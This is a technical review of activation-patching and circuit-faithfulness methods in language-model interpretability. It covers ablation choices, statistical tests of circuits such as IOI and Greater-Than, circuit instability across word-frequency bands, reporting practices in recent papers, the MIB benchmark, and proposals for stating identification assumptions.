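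In the IOI task, an average over ABC prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, because that is true of every ABC prompt, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zero ablation removes this information, so to pass, a circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name. A reader of the companion post pointed out that an average over ordinary web text should remove the information as well as zeros do, and Miller and colleagues agreed. The term "mean ablation" therefore specifies the task only if the researcher also says which prompts were averaged.

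### Defaults and exact claims

Patching results depend on the method used, and researchers have responded to this in two ways. Some recommend a default. Zhang and Nanda favour symmetric replacement and logit difference, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between prompts to ablation in most situations, and Li and Janson propose optimal ablation. Miller and colleagues instead recommend describing the procedure exactly and stating which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

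A shared default test makes results from different papers comparable and prevents researchers from trying several tests and reporting the most flattering result. But if two researchers disagree about whether a circuit should include the step that makes the model output a name, they need different ablations, and the default would be the wrong test for at least one of them.

Stating the claim resolves such disagreements, but it doesn't justify choices such as whether to average over four prompts or a hundred, or whether to average before or after dividing. Nobody intends a circuit's task to depend on these choices. They are questions of measurement, and conventions would help with them. Researchers also have to state the claim before running the test, because otherwise they can present any disappointing score as the result of setting the wrong task.

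Miller and colleagues firmly recommend ablating edges if a circuit consists of edges, and respecting token positions if the circuit specifies them. These rules follow from what researchers already claim when they propose a circuit, which may be why they are less controversial than a preferred replacement value.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other sets of components would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this with formal tests. They applied three strict ones to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

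- Equivalence. The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The test allowed the circuit's share to be between 40% and 60%.
- Independence. After the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality. Removing any edge should have a larger effect than removing a presumably useless one. To find out how large the effect of a useless edge is, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from them.

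| Circuit | Prompts on which it beat the model (%) | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10 | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but an appendix states that it failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect.

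Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit performs much worse than the full model. The test measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was 1% worse on every prompt would fail completely. Passing the independence test is weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the test detects no relationship, and a test on a small dataset is more likely to miss one. Shi and colleagues note that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure.

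When testing minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without much effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, which they attribute to components such as the Negative Name Movers.

They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones assembled from paths through the model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits contain something important, although a random circuit of that size may lack a few essential edges.

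In tests that removed the circuits for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt unexpectedly did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same for the IOI heads. Replacing only the circuit's activations can make them conflict with the rest, whereas replacing every activation is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, so even a comparison with random circuits depends on the replacement value.

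### Different circuits for the same computation

Faithfulness tests evaluate one circuit at a time, but researchers also compare circuits, and often take a difference in edges as a sign that the model works differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference by changing the words in the prompts without changing the task.

Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control group that drew on all four. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, with a fresh set of prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

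Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, rare words gave larger circuits. A researcher could conclude from this that the models process rare and common words differently.

The researchers tested that conclusion by adding the edges found in only one group to those found in all five. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly have helped with words from their own band. The table gives overlap as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, and the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

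| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Average gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Each band's edges helped almost as much with other bands. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs for their band, so most were probably arbitrary choices between routes that worked equally well. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five groups recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

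The original band kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it vanished under zero ablation. That argument is weak, since zero ablation reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance and left little room for any difference. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in those three models it averaged 4.8 to 6.9 points, more than under resampling. A slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

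The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

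In Pythia-1.4B, as few as 21% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit did about equally well on the others' test prompts. Instability in a circuit's edges, such as Méloux and colleagues measured, is a problem for anyone who wants to identify the one circuit behind a behaviour, but it doesn't imply that the model's computation is unstable.

Node and edge tests gave different results here too, but the difference was in the opposite direction from the IOI circuit's. The researchers tested the edges common to all five groups, first keeping only those edges and then keeping every outgoing connection from the components involved. Accuracy was 22 to 85 points higher in the second, more lenient test. Edge ablation can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on whether the extra connections hinder or help the behaviour.

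Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that two circuits work differently. They also advise running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. They found a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement, though rare words did not consistently give larger circuits for that task. They tested both tasks on the same family of models. Their circuits also did not distinguish between token positions, so they could have missed a difference in where the models use an edge.

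Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating several mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model can use several mechanisms within what researchers treat as one task. A search that averages over all the prompts merges these mechanisms into a single circuit. Its proposed remedy is to group prompts that seem to rely on similar mechanisms and search for a circuit in each group. These groups would need the same transfer test, because separate searches can return different circuits even when the mechanism is the same.

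## How papers reported patching before and after the audits

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the methods of seven well-known patching papers from 2020 to 2023 and reported that each method differed from all the others in at least one respect. Their comparison is a starting point for asking whether the audits changed what researchers do.

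### Seven papers and seven methods

The table gives their entries for the six choices. In every paper, the researchers either denoised the proposed circuit or noised everything outside it, so the last column covers two choices.

| Subject | Units | Patched parts | Inserted value | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean run | All | Denoise circuit |
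| Factual recall (ROME) | Layers | Nodes | Clean run | Chosen | Denoise circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Paths to find it, nodes to test it | Mean | Chosen | Noise the rest |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted run | All | Noise the rest |
| Docstring | Heads | Nodes | Clean run | Chosen to find it, all to test it | Denoise circuit |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted run | All | Noise the rest |
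| Sports Players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted run | Chosen | Noise the rest |

The Greater-Than study's method differs from ACDC's only in patching paths instead of edges, and from the Sports Players study's only in its token positions.

The entry for gender bias needs correcting. Vig and colleagues swapped neurons only at the profession word, although they swapped attention weights across the whole sentence. They also inserted activations from the prompt about a man into the prompt about a nurse. This is denoising only if one treats the prompt about a man as the clean one. Even with both corrections, their method still differs from the other six.

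The IOI entry is incomplete. Wang and colleagues used average activations to test the finished circuit, but they found it by path patching with activations from individual ABC prompts.

The factual-recall entry is accurate, but the table has no column for how researchers produced the corrupted run, so the entry leaves out the Gaussian noise that later caused the most argument.

The papers differed even more in their output measures. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities, Meng and colleagues a probability, Wang and colleagues the logit difference, and Conmy and colleagues KL divergence. The docstring study counted how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions, and the Greater-Than study used a measure designed for its task.

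### Eleven papers from 2025 and 2026

Eleven papers illustrate what researchers have done since the first audit. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

Two papers study simple tasks that models often get wrong. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) gave models short Python functions whose names or comments contradicted the code. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to count the letters in a word.

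*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) looked for attention heads that help a model when it writes out its reasoning. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) patched a model that predicts numbers in tables. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

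The other six papers cover a wide range of subjects. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) examines how models read values from bar charts. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) is about when models start a citation, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) is about how they assemble words from several tokens. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examines constraints that a model seems to represent but doesn't use in its answer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) is about how models recover from corrupted input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences.

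| Paper | Difference between the two runs | Output measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | One or two edits to a snippet, with equal numbers of tokens | Share of the logit gap between two candidate outputs | Both |
| Datta and colleagues | The word, the letter to count, or both | Normalised logit difference | Denoising |
| Dura and colleagues | An example with or without written reasoning | Jensen–Shannon divergence and a normalised logit margin | Denoising |
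| Gupta and colleagues | Some input values shifted by a constant | Share of the change in the predicted number | Denoising |
| Munigety | The pair of names | Normalised logit difference | Denoising |
| *Inside VLM Chart Reading* | The chart or the question | Normalised log-probability margin for whole answers | Denoising |
| *How Do LLMs Cite?* | A relevant or a distracting source | Normalised logit difference between "[" and "." | Both |
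| *Inside the LLM Word Factory* | A word the model assembles or fails to assemble | Similarity between internal representations | Denoising |
| *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* | A constraint stated explicitly or not | Change in the log-probability gap between two answers | Denoising |
| *Spontaneous Context Restoration* | Some number tokens corrupted | Absolute change in the target token's logit | Denoising |
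| *Alignment is Localized* | Base or tuned model, same text | Log-probability difference between two answers | Between models |

Most of these papers corrupt the input by changing its content, as Zhang and Nanda advised, but some, such as *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, still use Gaussian noise.

Eight of the eleven papers compare one answer with another on a logarithmic scale. For single-token answers, this is the logit difference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* extends the comparison to numbers of several tokens by adding up the log probability of each token given the ones before it. The result is no longer a simple logit difference, but it covers all of "125" rather than only its first token.

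The other three papers use different measures. Gupta and colleagues had no competing answers to compare, because their model outputs a number. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* measures similarity two layers before the end, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model's output changed. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from the target token's logit, then averages the absolute change in the result. The subtraction removes shifts that affect all tokens equally, but because the change is absolute, a patch that raises the result gets the same score as one that lowers it by the same amount.

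### Credit to the audits

Papers may follow the audits' advice without having been influenced by it. The logit difference is the clearest example, since Wang and colleagues used it in 2022, before either audit. The next table therefore lists the reasons five of the papers give for their choices, along with their sample sizes and treatment of uncertainty.

| Paper | Examples patched | Uncertainty in the patching results | Role of the audits |
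|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | 45 sets of snippets in four models | Significance tests and alternative cutoffs | Cites Zhang and Nanda, with Wang and colleagues, for the score |
| Datta and colleagues | 1,000 | None | Cites both guides only when describing the method |
| Dura and colleagues | 32 | Averages in the main text, individual results in an appendix | Cites Zhang and Nanda on the need to choose corruption and metrics carefully |
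| Gupta and colleagues | 512 | No error bars | Cites Heimersheim and Nanda only for the method |
| Munigety | 30 pairs | None with the patching scores | Follows Wang and colleagues for the metric |

Only Abdelsalam and colleagues directly cite an audit for a particular choice, and they credit the IOI paper as well. Dura and colleagues took the general warning from Zhang and Nanda, but they chose Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two complete sets of probabilities, because they expected written reasoning to change the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary.

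Datta et al. prefer logit difference to probability for much the same reasons as the audits, but they present the argument as their own and cite Wang et al. and Conmy et al. for the metric. The audits may have influenced them, but the paper doesn't provide evidence of this.

### Problems that remain in the results

A normalised score is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap can inflate it. This exaggerated the peak in the earlier arithmetic results.

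Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that had to add 50 numbers and square the total. They first replaced 25 of the numbers with random ones to corrupt the input. Some predictions rose and others fell, so the average gap was only about −0.05. With such a small gap, some heads seemed to have large effects, but the effects changed with the random seed. The researchers then added 3 to ten of the numbers, which gave a gap of −1.81, and reported only those results. Their reason for abandoning random replacement differed from Zhang and Nanda's concern that noise disturbs the model's mechanism.

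Other papers exclude small gaps, but their cutoffs vary widely. Datta and colleagues required a gap of more than 0.5 logits. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked their results after excluding gaps below 0.10, and repeated the check with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.25. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports that no gap was smaller than 0.000001, which rules out division by zero but does little to prevent inflated scores.

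Averaging can cause trouble too. Datta and colleagues combined scores *s* from different positions and templates with a weighted average:

combined score = sum of |*s*| × *s* ÷ sum of |*s*|

The researchers weighted each score by its magnitude so that many near-zero scores wouldn't hide a strong effect. But this weighting can change the average substantially. If one score is 0.5 and nine are zero, the ordinary average is 0.05 and the weighted average is 0.5. The weighting can also change the sign. Six scores of 0.1 and one of −0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.04 but a weighted average of −0.03. The sign matters because the researchers interpret a negative score for one late attention head as further evidence that the head suppresses the right answer.

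Datta and colleagues patched only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer on the clean prompt, which also limits what they can conclude. The models gave the right count only about a third of the time, close to chance. The patching results therefore describe prompts on which the model did comparatively well, although the paper is about why models fail.

A small sample of 32 problems limits what Dura and colleagues' results can show. They ranked heads by how far patching moved a run without written reasoning towards one with it, then zeroed the top heads while the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%, whereas zeroing randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.50%. But zeroing heads selected by inserting random activations reduced it to 12.50%, which is only four more correct answers than with the heads selected by patching. If each of those four problems were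 equally likely to favour either set of heads, all four would favour the same set one time in eight.

Significance tests also have limits, as the experiment on Python functions shows. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that patching the edited part of a snippet closed a median of 1.01 of the logit gap and worked best around layer 2. Patching the last token of the prompt closed 1.00 and worked best near the end of the model. The tests strongly support this early-to-late order, but the experiment's design and the model's architecture make it almost inevitable. The two snippets are identical apart from one or two edits, so replacing the edited tokens early on turns one prompt into the other. The model also has to compute its answer from the last token.

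The tokens in between are more informative. Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for those where a patch closed at least 0.3 of the gap and found a median of one per run. These tokens had their largest effects around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52. The cutoff raises that median by excluding weaker tokens, but they report a similar pattern with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5.

Munigety reports that patching recovered the known IOI circuit, but the per-head results single out only the three Name Movers and head 10.7, four of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. Zhang and Nanda had already found the same bias towards Name Movers when they replaced the names that supply the answer. Munigety also tested the result on reworded prompts, where head 9.9 alone still closed 0.96 of the gap, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

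### Control patches

Some recent papers compare their patches with controls, which can help show that the effect wouldn't follow from just any disturbance. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One takes activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that doesn't depend on the tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the main patch has a larger effect than both controls.

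*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* goes further by setting its criterion in advance. Patching in activations from a prompt that states the constraint had to shift the log-probability gap by more than 1 where the constraint applied, and by no more than 1 in either direction where the researchers had removed it. The second threshold rules out patches that favour the right answer regardless of the constraint.

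Dura and colleagues also inserted activations from a different problem. These still had an effect, though a weaker one than activations from the same problem, and random activations did not reproduce it. This suggests that the heads carry some information that is useful across problems, as well as details specific to each problem.

### Defaults in shared software

Many researchers run patching experiments with TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's activations. Abdelsalam, Datta, Dura and Munigety all used it, but their experiments used different corruptions, output measures and token positions.

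Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that offers many ablation methods and circuit searches. This range suits their view that researchers should choose a test to match their claim.

*reward-lens* (2026) is a library for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. It treats the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected answer as the corrupted one, and patches by noising unless the user chooses otherwise. It also offers zero ablation, with a warning that zeros take the model outside its normal range.

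This default is convenient because preference data already come in pairs, but the two answers can differ in length and wording. The library copies activations position by position over their shared length, so the activations at the thirtieth token of one answer replace those at the thirtieth token of the other, even if the two tokens have unrelated roles in their sentences. Researchers who build matched prompts avoid this problem.

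### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A benchmark can standardize more of the patching procedure than a library can. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods for finding circuits and variables. Its four main tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs (the corrupted prompts), and all evaluations insert activations from them.

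The audits directly influenced Mueller and colleagues, who chose the logit difference as their output measure because Zhang and Nanda recommended it. They cite Miller and colleagues to show that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and add that the output measure also helps define it and that no measure is perfect.

They also separated two meanings of faithfulness that earlier papers had mixed. Let *m* be the logit difference, *N* the full model, *C* the circuit and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Then

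*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and combines the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of *f* over sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − *f*|, and zero is best. If *f* were 1.5 at every size, the CPR would be 1.5 and the CMD 0.5. If it were 0.5 at every size, both would be 0.5. Exaggerating the behaviour therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD as much as an equal shortfall would.

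In late 2025, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to a shared task on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, which means that the winning circuits gave the right name more than twice the advantage that the full model did, on average over circuit sizes. CPR doesn't measure how accurately a circuit describes the model, and these circuits would describe it poorly.

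The results also show how a default can favour some methods. Edge attribution patching can search for circuits using mean, counterfactual or optimal replacement values, but the benchmark always tests the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. The first column of scores below comes from a model trained to follow a known circuit, so researchers could check the edges directly.

| Replacement value in the search | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
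|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

In GPT-2 small, the search that used the same replacement value as the test did far better than the others. In Qwen it did only slightly better, and in the model with a known circuit it came last by a small margin. One model with a known circuit isn't enough to determine which search is best, but the large difference in GPT-2 small may be partly due to the search and the test using the same replacement value.

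One team responded to the instability of circuit searches by resampling the training data many times and dropping edges whose estimated effects were positive in some samples and negative in others. The method's CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the best earlier methods in the table, but for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.45, compared with 0.09. The tables give no margins of error, so the 0.01 difference on IOI may mean little.

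The benchmark gives researchers a standard way to compare search methods. Those who study bar charts or misleading code comments still have to design and justify the prompt pairs, and most of the choices in the eleven papers arise at that step.

### Missing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether interpretability papers explain why their results support their conclusions, which a paper can fail to do even when it describes its procedure completely. They use the term "identification assumptions", from economics and statistics, for the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. For patching, they list three: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally unused, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

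A high score doesn't establish these conditions, as Makelov and colleagues had shown for the second one.

In the first part of the audit, one coder read the abstracts of ten papers and searched their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed such assumptions, and four stated none. The coder judged that the researchers in five papers had treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and that those in three more had done so with caveats.

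Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. All ten date from 2022 to 2024, and several are about other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. The audit therefore can't show whether papers on patching improved after 2023.

The second part covered 30 papers, and the count of papers with a dedicated section was again zero. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. A count of zero was therefore almost inevitable and adds little to the result from the first ten papers.

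The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on 57% of papers when judging whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for whether papers used a score in place of assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

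Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. They may be right, but unclear coding rules or a lack of full texts could also have lowered agreement.

Lin and Liu's judgement of the IOI paper is also open to question. They record no test in it that could have counted against its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, found sets of heads for which it differed greatly from the model, and published the failure. That test bears directly on the first of Lin and Liu's three assumptions, although the paper has no section with that heading.

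Patching papers did comparatively well in the second part. Under the stricter count, two of seven used a score in place of assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu credit this to earlier work on the illusions and failures of patching. With only seven papers and such low agreement between coders, the result is weak evidence that the criticism had an effect.

Recent patching papers offer evidence for both sides of this argument. They generally state their prompts, output measure and patching direction, often with a formula, so another researcher could see how the patching was done. Some also test an assumption without calling it one, for example by patching random heads or checking that a patch has no effect where it should have none. But a control patch can't rule out a pathway that the analysis missed, and a precise formula doesn't explain why its result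 identifies a mechanism.

### Proposals for better reporting

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- It names the strategy that supports the claim.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions and the evidence for each.
- For each main assumption, the paper provides a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of what would count against it.
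- The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They accept that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty statements. A paper that only describes what happened in an experiment, without causal language, would be exempt.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, are more cautious about fixed rules. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because they used different methods.

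They propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. Such material already exists in forum posts, social media threads and private messages, but newcomers may never find it. Practices that prove useful would gradually become guidelines, which researchers could still revise. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. One precedent is a standard in biology that lists the minimum information researchers should report about experiments measuring gene activity.

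Lan and colleagues suggest patching with several sets of prompts and recording how the results vary. Datta and colleagues' three kinds of corruption and Munigety's reworded prompts are examples of this. Following the suggestion would also have exposed the problem that Gupta and colleagues found with random replacement. But Lan and colleagues describe their guidelines as early examples and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The platform would also depend on unpaid work that earns researchers less recognition than a new paper.

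Kadu and colleagues offer the most specific proposal for patching, a checklist with six items:

1. State which kinds of mechanism are under consideration and how the analysis summarises activations, before using the outputs to adjust either. Record when each decision was made relative to seeing the data.
2. Record the activations that each intervention produces, as well as the model's outputs.
3. Use the same range of activation values when comparing two patching designs.
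4. Check a fitted model's predictions against new interventions before trusting its margins of error.
5. To claim that one component's effect stays the same when another changes, test the two together and set the size of an acceptable difference in advance.
6. Account for unequal variation and for repeated use of the same source prompts, and choose heads, prompts or templates as the unit of statistical analysis to suit the experiment.

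The third item came from a mistake the researchers found in their own comparison. They had patched single sites with values that went beyond the clean and replacement activations by up to half the distance between them, but had patched pairs of sites only with the replacement activations. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching then seemed to provide weaker evidence than single patches about at least one difference between possible mechanisms. When they repeated the joint patches over the wider range, this happened in only nine runs.

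The first item also came from a practical problem. Kadu and colleagues chose how to summarise activations based on the same data they later scored. They found signs that this had exaggerated the difference between two designs, even though they had not looked at the model's outputs when choosing.

Much of the checklist is for researchers who compare possible mechanisms mathematically, which few of the eleven papers attempt, but the last item applies more widely. Abdelsalam and colleagues' 720 patching runs, for example, reuse the same 45 sets of snippets across four models, two kinds of conflict and two patching directions. The researchers tested each combination separately. Treating all 720 runs as independent examples would have made the results look more certain than they were.
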